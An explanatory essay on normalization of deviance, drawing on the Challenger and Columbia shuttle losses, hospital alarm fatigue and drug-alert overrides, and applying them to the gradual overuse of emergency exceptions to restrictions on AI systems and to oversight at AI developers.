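# Normalization of deviance and the creeping use of emergency exceptions to AI safety restrictions

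## Rules, exceptions and how they loosen

Normalization of deviance happens when an organization comes to treat departures from its own standards as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Researchers have since reported the same process in healthcare, rail, aviation, nuclear power, and oil and gas. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI companies and governments now write restrictions, which are rules on what an AI system may do, who may use it, or when a developer may train or release it. Many of these rules allow exceptions, which are permitted departures that the drafters usually expect people to need rarely.

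A hypothetical case shows how that expectation can fail. A power company uses an AI to defend its computers against attacks, including attacks by other AI systems. The AI can cut off an infected machine or lock an account within seconds, but it may act only inside the company's own network. The limit exists because attacks often come through computers that the attacker has broken into, such as those of a dental practice or another utility, and shutting them down could hurt innocent people. The company then adds a clause that lets the duty officer lift the limit during a severe attack and requires the officer to write an account afterwards.

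It is easy to see why someone would want an emergency exception that lets a defender act outside its own network, since attackers have no such limit. If the server controlling the attack is at a hosting firm abroad, a defender confined to its own network can only keep cleaning up the damage, and nobody can convene the board at three in the morning to approve anything further.

Now suppose the first use goes well. Malicious software has reached 400 of the company's machines, the duty officer lifts the limit, the AI disables the steering server, and the spread stops within the hour. No outsider complains. Two months later an attack reaches 320 machines, and the duty officer lifts the limit again because 320 is close to 400 and lifting it worked last time. The same happens with the next attack, which reaches 256. Staff learn that lifting the limit saves them a night of cleaning up by hand, managers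 like the shorter outages, and a form with a drop-down menu replaces the written account. After a year, the AI works outside the network most weeks, although nobody at the company ever decided that it should.

### Four ways around a rule

The power company could let its AI outside the network through a waiver, an override, an emergency departure or a revision of the rule, and people easily confuse these.

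A waiver is a formal decision, made in advance, to accept that a requirement will not be met. The head of security might sign one before a holiday weekend to let the AI access two suppliers' networks until Monday. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts that members of the presidential commission that investigated Challenger took "waive" to mean "ignore", when at NASA a waiver was a signed and recorded document that managers could issue only after an extra review.

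In an override, the person operating the system at the time bypasses a warning or a block. For example, an analyst sees a message that the system has stopped an outbound action, clicks "proceed", and the AI continues. The only record may be a line in a log, with no second signature and no reason given.

An emergency departure means breaking a rule during an emergency under a clause that allows it and requires a later account. The duty officer accepts that the rule is sound and applies tonight, but makes an emergency departure because obeying the rule looks worse.

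A revision changes the rule itself. If the company rewrote its policy so that the AI could always disable servers at certain hosting firms, an AI that did so when there was no emergency would be following the rules. The new rule might be foolish, but people who object to it can read it, see when it was adopted and compare it with the old one. Using the emergency clause every week has much the same effect, but the company never debates the change.

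### Vaughan's concept

Vaughan meant something fairly narrow by "normalized". *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), an article for people who fight wildfires, describes official decisions in which managers and engineers first treated a piece of information as a signal of potential danger and then, after considering it, reinterpreted it as acceptable and non-deviant.

Normalization of deviance is measured against the organization's own earlier standard. A practice that outsiders find reckless counts only if the organization itself once regarded it as a problem. NASA once regarded damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets as a problem, since the designers had expected none, but by 1985 the agency was routinely flying with such damage.

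The people involved also follow procedure, which surprised Vaughan. She had picked Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct, and she closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations. In the thirteenth month, she found that all three had complied with NASA's rules. "My hypothesis went into the trash can," Vaughan writes. She concluded that the disaster came from mistake rather than misconduct, and that it could have happened without anyone intending harm or even thinking they were cutting corners.

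Going back through nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters, she reconstructed a cycle of five steps that repeated launch after launch:

1. A signal of potential danger appears.
2. Officials formally acknowledge it.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle launches.

When the shuttle came home safely, the acceptance in step four became a precedent, and the next damage was judged against it instead of the original design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compares NASA's flight experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger deviations.

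At the power company, each attack that justified lifting the limit was a fifth smaller than the one before, a difference too small to cause alarm. After ten such steps, an attack on 43 machines counts as severe, where it once took 400 (0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11). If the officer had compared each attack with the original attack on 400 machines, the gap would have reached 36 percent by the third use of the exception, and somebody might have questioned it.

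Vaughan regards the first acceptance as the critical one. Each later decision looked correct and unremarkable on its own, and the people making them could not see that they all ran in the same direction. The pattern of evidence made this even harder to see. Some signals were mixed, with damage on one flight, a fix, and then several clean flights. Others were weak because the circumstances seemed too odd to recur. When damage began to appear on every flight, engineers took the regularity as a sign that they understood the joint. The defensive AI could produce the same patterns. It might accidentally take down a clinic's booking system, then behave well five times in a row. If it took down a booking system every time, the outage could become a routine entry on the form.

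But the five steps are also a fair description of how engineers learn. They notice something unexpected, study it, and sometimes discover that the original standard was too strict. An organization that could never do this would be stuck with its earliest guesses. NASA's mistake was not noticing that its standard had changed. Someone reading the paperwork later can detect such a change only if somebody has kept the original standard and measures each new case against it.

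### Rasmussen's boundary

Vaughan's cycle proceeds through official decisions, documented at each step. Practice can also slide with hardly any decisions. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a general account of how this happens in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which describes work as movement within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the workload is more than people can bear; and the third is the limit of safe performance.

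Inside the space, people try different ways of working, and Rasmussen compares these small variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give the variations a direction. Management creates a "cost gradient" by steadily pushing for efficiency, and workers discover for themselves an "effort gradient" toward whatever is easier. Both push work away from the first two edges, so it gradually moves toward the safety limit. Gradual movement of this kind is usually called drift, whatever causes it.

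People would presumably stop short of the safety limit if they could see it. Rasmussen's explanation of why they can't is the most useful part of the model for anyone writing an emergency clause. Hazardous systems have several layers of defence, so when one is breached another holds, and nobody sees an effect or gets a warning. Under cost pressure, the layers tend to decay together. How close one person is to the limit also depends on what others have done, perhaps in another department. Rasmussen traces the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to separate decisions about vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and crew routines, each of which looked sensible to whoever made it. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online course page on the model, adds that the limit is blurry in most real systems and can move as the organization and its technology change.

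At the power company, the duty officer may be less careful about when to lift the limit because a reviewer will read the account on Monday. The reviewer skims the account, assuming that the duty officer, who was there, must have had reasons. Each relies on the other to be careful after both have become less so, and nothing bad happens for months.

Rasmussen did not think that every broken rule was a sign of a problem. He observes that people at work practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by obeying all of them. After an accident, it is easy to find someone who broke a rule by following established practice. Critics of the drift idea say that investigators recognize drift only because they know the outcome.

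Rasmussen's views on remedies follow from the model. If an organization widens the safety margin, people will probably adapt until they have used it up. A safety campaign counteracts the cost gradient only for as long as somebody keeps it going. He put most hope in making the limit visible to the people working near it and letting them practise there.

### The amoral calculator

A simpler explanation, which scholars call the "amoral calculator" view, competes with both accounts. On this view, managers know they are risking safety, weigh the danger against the schedule or the budget, and go ahead. This was the common reading of Challenger after the commission reported, and Vaughan shared it at first. "It looked like you had amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind," she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The physicist Richard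 Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared NASA's conduct to Russian roulette.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board answered that someone playing Russian roulette knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff, judging one launch at a time, did not see their situation that way. Vaughan points out that every launch had a morning and an afternoon window, and that forecasters expected a much warmer afternoon. If managers had privately believed that the cold made the launch unsafe, they could have waited a few hours, even if they cared only about the schedule.

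That is good evidence about NASA in 1986, but it does not show that amoral calculators are rare elsewhere. Vaughan, whose earlier work dealt with corporate crime, had no reason to think they were. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had argued hardest against launching, disliked her account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The Columbia board kept individual responsibility in its report alongside the organizational causes, which seems right.

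Which explanation is correct matters in practice for the power company. Audits and penalties should catch or deter a calculator, in this case a duty officer who invents severe attacks. But an officer who sincerely believes that 43 machines is a severe attack will pass the audit, because every form will be complete and every account truthful.

### Applying the idea to AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, side with Vaughan in this dispute and apply her view to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They draw on three disasters: Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms from these cases and the wider literature, and argue that all four now operate at AI developers at once.

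Production pressure is the pressure to put schedule, cost, mission or competition ahead of safety requirements. It can be recognized by a reversed burden of proof, in which people who urge caution must show that a launch is dangerous, when others should have to show that it is safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same reversal in the race among a few AI companies and between the United States and China.

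False assurance from prior success means taking the absence of disaster as proof of safety. This inference is weaker than it feels. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the chance of losing one had been 12 percent per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about one time in twenty. In AI, as Barkett and colleagues describe it, a model passes its tests and goes into use without incident, and people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound.

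*System Effects* defines Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" as the way an organization's structure, and its overseers' dependence on others for information, obscure the seriousness of a problem. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. At NASA, technical arguments that took a day at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. Barkett and colleagues point to safety teams at AI companies whose findings may never reach the people who decide on release, and they cite public resignations by safety researchers.

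They consider weakened oversight the mechanism that is furthest along in AI. Boeing employees carried out much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Similarly, AI developers define, run and enforce most of the evaluations that are supposed to constrain them.

This whole argument rests on case studies. Barkett and colleagues measured nothing inside an AI company, and they chose their disasters for the quality of the records. Such cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. The researchers acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and the resignations and rewritten safety policies would look much the same if the companies were simply learning under difficult conditions.

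Another problem is that Vaughan's concept needs an earlier standard to depart from. Barkett and colleagues themselves say that AI has no mature standard, so industry practice becomes the baseline. "Normalization of deviance" only loosely describes a company that never had a standard. The term fits better where a company has put a rule in writing, as the power company did.

Barkett and colleagues also propose a partial test for telling learning from normalization. A company's policy revisions should follow new safety information if it is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing. The power company could run a similar check on its own log, to see whether use of the clause rose after attackers changed their methods or after the night shift shrank by two people.

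## The space shuttle: accepted damage and thousands of waivers

The space shuttle is the best-documented case of an organization loosening its own standard, because NASA wrote down nearly every decision and two official inquiries published the records. The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, each a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas never to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, traced how that expectation changed.

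### From no damage to acceptable damage

The first warnings came more than three years before the first flight. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a motor case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened slightly, although its engineers had calculated that pressure would close it. In a memo that October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". Ray drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The commission found no reply to either.

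Damage to the rings appeared on the second flight. These are the flights that changed the standard, with the temperature of the joints at launch:

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Gas burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring | Marshall did not raise it at the next flight's top-level readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in two joints | NASA accepted "some" erosion, up to a calculated 0.090 inch |
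| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Gas got past primary rings; heat reached a backup ring | NASA accepted the risk |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring lost 0.171 inch and never sealed; its backup lost 0.032 inch | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |

In 1982, Marshall's managers finally accepted Ray's point that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. That December they reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. The shuttle's requirements did not allow such a part, so the joint needed a waiver. A headquarters official, Michael Weeks, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two program officials told the commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied their account.

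After the waiver, everyone should have known that the backup ring no longer counted, but people did not quite believe in the risk they had formally accepted. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program at the time, testified that when he approved the waiver he had expected two working seals on most flights. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as having a backup long after the change.

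After flight 41-B, Thiokol supplied the reasoning used to justify later launches. It calculated that a jet of hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inch missing. The margin was only about 5 percent, although later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inch. This reasoning allowed a range of damage, although the original design had allowed none. Marshall concluded in its problem-tracking system that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

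Some of the damage came from a safety check. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to confirm that they sealed. Putty in the joint could hide a leaking ring at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and on launch hot gas shot through them at the rings. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with problems rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first increase and to 88 percent after the second. Witnesses from both organizations admitted knowing that the check could contribute to erosion, but they had kept the higher pressure because it confirmed that each ring could seal.

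Flight 51-C was more worrying because gas had got past primary rings before they sealed. Boisjoly recalled that the grease between the rings was "jet black". In February 1985, Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made the leak more likely and that the next flight might leak too, but called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Two weeks later, headquarters received a one-page version of an 18-page analysis, which did not mention temperature.

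Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. In a booster joint, the ring had well under a second to seal. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

### The constraint and its waivers

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in response. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight. Mulloy waived this one for six consecutive flights from July 1985 to January 1986.

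Rogers asked what a constraint meant in that case. A constraint was supposed to stop launches, but Mulloy explained that it only required the project to "address" the problem at each readiness review, by checking that recent damage was within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held.

Mulloy argued on technical grounds that the low-pressure leak check had failed to reveal a bad ring, and that the stronger check would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out, however, that Thiokol had predicted a maximum loss of 0.090 inch and the ring had lost 0.171. The similar analysis for the joints between segments (the "field joints", one of which later failed on Challenger) was therefore suspect too. Mulloy had put no constraint on those joints.

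In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, while a task force at his company was still trying to solve it. When Rogers asked him why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy testified that this was an error, but as a result Challenger flew with no record of a constraint or a waiver.

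The commission and Vaughan disagree over whether the waivers broke NASA's rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle program, and the commission found that those managers had apparently never heard of this one. Vaughan concluded that the apparent violations had complied with the rules.

Vaughan and the commission can both be partly right, since the power to lift a constraint is separate from the duty to report it. Mulloy testified that waiving the constraint was his responsibility, which fits Vaughan's account of people following procedure. The commission has the stronger case on reporting. It searched the briefing documents for the readiness reviews and found no mention of the constraint or the waivers, and it concluded that no system required all levels of management to consider them. Similarly, if the power company's duty officer can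 declare the emergency, lift the limit and decide whether the board needs to know, the officer could follow the procedure perfectly without the board learning anything.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 22°F overnight. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed and argued against launching in a telephone conference with NASA that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Thiokol had never before advised against a launch.

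The engineers' case was weak. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. According to the Rogers Commission, Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules, and that the new rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

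Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Lund told the commission that Marshall had always made the company prove it was ready to fly, and that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He had not noticed the reversal until days after the call.

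Mulloy called the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, later that night to discuss the booster recovery ships, and did not mention the rings. Mulloy maintained afterwards that the matter belonged at his level and that no waiver had been necessary, because the launch rules set no limit on joint temperature. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, had argued that there was a limit, since NASA had qualified the motor only down to 40°F. Mulloy took that figure to mean the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because that much propellant would barely cool even if the motor stood for hours at 100 below zero.

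Without such a rule, nobody at NASA had to sign a waiver and give a reason for launching in the cold. A safety representative might have asked why there was no rule, but no one had thought to invite one to the conference. Challenger lifted off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F.

### What 24 safe flights can prove

Mulloy appealed to 24 successful flights, and anyone might make the same argument for an exception that has worked so far. The strength of that argument can be calculated.

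Suppose every launch carries the same unknown chance *p* of losing the shuttle, and before the first flight all values of *p* from 0 to 1 seem equally likely (a uniform prior). After *n* flights without a loss, the best estimate of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2), so after 24 safe flights it is 1/26, or just under 4 percent.

A more cautious approach is to find how high *p*, the chance of losing the shuttle on any one launch, could be before the record became surprising. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24, which falls to 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12 percent. The safe flights were therefore fairly good evidence that the risk was lower than one in five per launch, but hardly any evidence that the shuttle was safe by ordinary standards.

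Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He observed that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

No flight record could have justified that number, because NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to bring the cautious bound down to 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights also could not settle the argument between the managers and the engineers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 percent if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if the managers were right, so the record was poor evidence for either side. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

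A uniform prior is open to criticism, because nobody in 1981 thought a 90 percent loss rate was as likely as a 1 percent loss rate. Records of other rockets would have been a better starting point. Feynman cited 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25, and thought great care might reduce the rate to 1 in 100. Both rates are far higher than the managers' estimate.

All these calculations assume that the next flight will be like the earlier ones, but Challenger's last flight had no comparable predecessor because its joints were 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. With *n* = 0, the formula for the best estimate gives one half, which is simply the prior. If NASA had counted the four launches at 63°F or below as roughly comparable, the cautious bound would have been 53 percent. All four had come back with damage or signs of heating in the field joints.

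The managers missed this pattern because they looked only at the flights with damage, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above had shown damage, compared with all four of the colder launches. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. It is easier to choose the right comparison after an accident, but Thiokol's engineers had already singled out temperature and needed only the data from the undamaged flights.

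The same arithmetic applies to the power company's emergency clause. If its AI had worked outside the network five times without hurting anyone, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 45 percent per use. If those five uses had all been at hosting firms, they would be even weaker evidence about the risk of a sixth on a hospital's network.

### Learning the wrong lesson from a near miss

Counting safe returns also means that a flight that nearly ended in disaster counts the same as a clean one. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people reason this way in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), and described the experiments again with Peter Madsen in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011).

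In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped some checks on an uncrewed spacecraft because time was short. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the ending varied. In one version the mission went smoothly, and in another a design flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants judged the manager as favorably after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, although the escape had exposed the flaw.

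Another experiment put participants in charge of a simulated Mars rover. They learned that a severe storm was 95 percent likely and that driving through it carried a 40 percent risk of wrecking the wheels. The researchers told half of them that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Three quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

Both groups said they understood that the risk was 40 percent. The rover's survival of earlier storms could have been a reason to think it sturdier than its designers had thought, but it made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it. If that also happens outside the laboratory, giving a duty officer an accurate risk figure will not be enough to stop use of the emergency clause from spreading.

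### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint and resumed flights in September 1988. Its next shuttle loss started with the foam insulation on the large external fuel tank. Pieces broke off during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. The original design did not allow for these strikes. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with good enough pictures to tell, and NASA had not met its own debris requirements on any mission.

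NASA came to accept damage from foam strikes differently from O-ring damage. The orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that NASA had always expected to replace some after each flight, and had budgeted the time and money. Foam damage was easy to add to the list of repairs. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA came to treat a safety problem as a maintenance problem, relying on experience rather than a thorough analysis of the hazard. Officials called the strikes "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA had introduced the label after Challenger to direct attention to more unusual problems, so problems with the label got less attention.

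Disturbingly, the board found no trail of increasingly worried memos like the one at Thiokol. In 1986, engineers who had the evidence argued against the launch, and someone could have listened to them. By 2003, the belief that foam was harmless was so widespread that there was little dissent before the final flight.

The largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. NASA had formally treated every loss it noticed from this ramp as an anomaly until October 2002, when a large piece dented part of a booster on flight STS-112. Managers gave that loss the lower status of an "action" item. They set the deadline for finding the cause after the next launch, then moved it to after the following one, Columbia's. The readiness review for the flight in between repeated the old reasons for thinking foam was safe. After foam hit Columbia, the manager who ran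 the team overseeing its mission called that reasoning "lousy" in an email.

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, and 82 seconds later a piece of foam from the ramp struck its left wing. Engineers who saw the film the next day made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. According to the Columbia board, managers expected the engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, which was hard to do without pictures. Lund had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof. The Columbia engineers had to rely on a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the orbiter broke up, killing all seven crew members.

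Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, held up a piece of foam at a press conference a few days later and discounted foam as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said, as Vaughan recounts. In tests for the board, foam knocked a 16-by-17-inch hole in a wing panel.

### Thousands of waivers

The foam was one accepted problem among thousands. The Columbia board found that NASA's list of hazards included 4,222 critical items, whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. About three quarters of these items (3,233) had waivers, and more than 36 percent of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

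NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, and a spacecraft cannot carry a spare for everything, so a waiver did not in itself mean that someone had been careless. But the waivers had no expiry date. An engineer might have had an excellent reason to accept a particular valve in 1990, but by 2003 the valve was older, the engineer might have retired, and nobody had to review the reason.

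The number of waivers also made the important ones hard to spot. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that NASA had almost 6,000 on record when Columbia was lost, counting those for less critical parts, and that most had been there since a clear-out after Challenger. A two-year review cut the total to about 500. Reviewers found thousands of waivers for parts that no longer flew, redesigned equipment, and abandoned procedures. Some were duplicates, and a single type of problem could account for hundreds.

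The cut of more than 90 percent was useful because it left managers with a waiver list short enough to read, but deleting a waiver for a part that no longer flies makes no flight safer. It also meant that managers had for years been approving launches with a list they could not realistically read. The clear-out after Challenger had not lasted, so there was little reason to expect a second one to last without a rule that made old waivers lapse.

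Under pressure to keep the number of waivers down, the shuttle program had become reluctant to add them and was finding other ways to "beat" the system, according to seven members of the group that checked NASA's preparations (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). The same members also praised much of the work. In February 2005, the fuel tank project, which had many gaps in its certification, announced that it would collect them in a "Verification Limitations Document", which would remove the need for any waivers. This put the gaps on paper but kept them out of the waiver count. The episode is a warning to anyone who plans to judge an emergency clause by how often people invoke it, because staff can bring the number down by calling the same action something else.

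### Who should own the waivers

The Columbia board thought that the shuttle program had too much power over its own rules. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member whom Warwick quoted in Flight International. The program was responsible for schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers of those requirements, so a manager who was behind schedule could decide whether to waive the rule causing the delay. The program also funded much of its own oversight, because NASA's safety offices got money from the programs they monitored.

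After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but, as Vaughan explains, left each field center with its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and was still funded by the work it was supposed to check.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, modeled partly on the US Navy's submarine program. The authority would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and have sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The power to define anomalies mattered as much as the power to grant waivers, because it would have stopped managers from downgrading the October 2002 foam strike on their own.

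NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer before the shuttle flew again in July 2005, and gave selected engineers personal warrants to rule on technical standards. Michael Griffin, who had become NASA's administrator that April, soon replaced the warrants with a broader arrangement that is still in use. Technical authority runs through the engineering organizations at the field centers up to the chief engineer, with parallel lines for safety and crew health. These officials are outside the program's chain of command, and disputes they cannot settle with a program manager can go up to the administrator.

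The arrangement was tested at the June 2006 readiness review for the second flight after Columbia. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching until NASA had fixed another area of foam on the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the foam endangered the orbiter more than the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station if the orbiter was damaged. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

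This was a great improvement on 1986. The objections reached the person making the decision, who had to answer them openly and take responsibility for the launch. But the two officials could only object, and the board had wanted a body with the power to refuse. The administrator who overruled them was also responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget.

Discovery's safe return does not show that Griffin was right, just as the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's loss did not show that the O-rings were safe. The shuttle's later record also cannot show that the reform worked. NASA flew 22 missions between the Columbia accident and the shuttle's retirement in 2011 without losing another crew, but that record is compatible with a risk of almost 13 percent per flight.

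## Ignored alarms in hospitals and approval prompts in AI coding agents

NASA's managers signed a form for nearly every exception they granted. Nurses silence alarms, doctors click past drug warnings, and programmers approve whatever an AI agent proposes, all without filling out a form. Each of these overrides takes a second or two, and people make them many times a day, so no organization could hold a readiness review for each one.

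### How alarm fatigue develops

People with alarm fatigue respond less to warnings because most of the warnings require no action. A patient in intensive care may be connected to a heart monitor, an oxygen sensor, a ventilator and several pumps, each with its own alarm so that staff don't miss a problem. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) that these devices could produce several hundred alarms per patient per day, and that 85 to 99 percent needed no clinical response. Common causes of these unnecessary alarms were limits set too tight, dried-out electrodes and sensors that had slipped.

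If a unit has ten patients and each sets off 300 alarms a day, spending one minute on each of the 3,000 alarms would take 50 hours of nursing time a day. If 99 percent of the alarms need no action, 30 a day do, but staff can't tell which 30 without going to look, so they start to guess. According to the commission, they also turn the volume down, switch alarms off, or widen the alarm limits beyond what is safe for the patient.

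Hospital staff who guess that an alarm can be ignored are usually right, which encourages them to ignore the next one. In the summer of 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care after a falling branch injured his head. His heart rate rose, his blood oxygen fell, and the alarms went off. Staff responded about an hour later, when a more urgent alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

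The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. A US Food and Drug Administration database held 566 reports of alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. Both counts are probably too low because hospitals underreport such events, and the commission warned against using its figures to estimate how common they are. The term "alarm-related" also covers problems other than alarm fatigue. Someone had wrongly turned an alarm off in 36 of the 98 events, but the alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30.

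Wearable monitors have since brought the same problem to other wards. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of the devices' alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Some hospitals disabled alarms because nurses had been unable to keep up with them.

This is closer to Rasmussen's drift than to Vaughan's cycle. Each nurse finds the least tiring way through a shift, and the alarm gradually stops working as a defense, although it still sounds. This happens without any committee deciding that a falling oxygen level is acceptable.

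### Drug alerts and repeated reminders

Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug might interact with another or when the patient is allergic to it. Studies had found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of these alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

One explanation for ignored alarms is overload, in which clinicians get so many alerts that they stop sorting the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitization, in which clinicians respond to an alert when it is new but respond less as they keep seeing it. A hospital facing overload should remove useless alerts, whereas one facing desensitization might do better to change how its alerts look.

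Ancker and colleagues examined three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City. Over that period, their software showed the clinicians nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

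Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If that effect compounds, a clinician who gets three more reminders per visit than a colleague will accept them at about a third of the colleague's rate (0.7 cubed is 0.34). Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

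Acceptance did not decline in the months after the health centers introduced six new reminders, so there was no sign of desensitization. An earlier study of a different alert, which asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, had found a fall from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks, so the effect may depend on the alert. The New York results are also correlations between clinicians. The researchers adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had, but doctors with many reminders may still have had better reasons to dismiss them.

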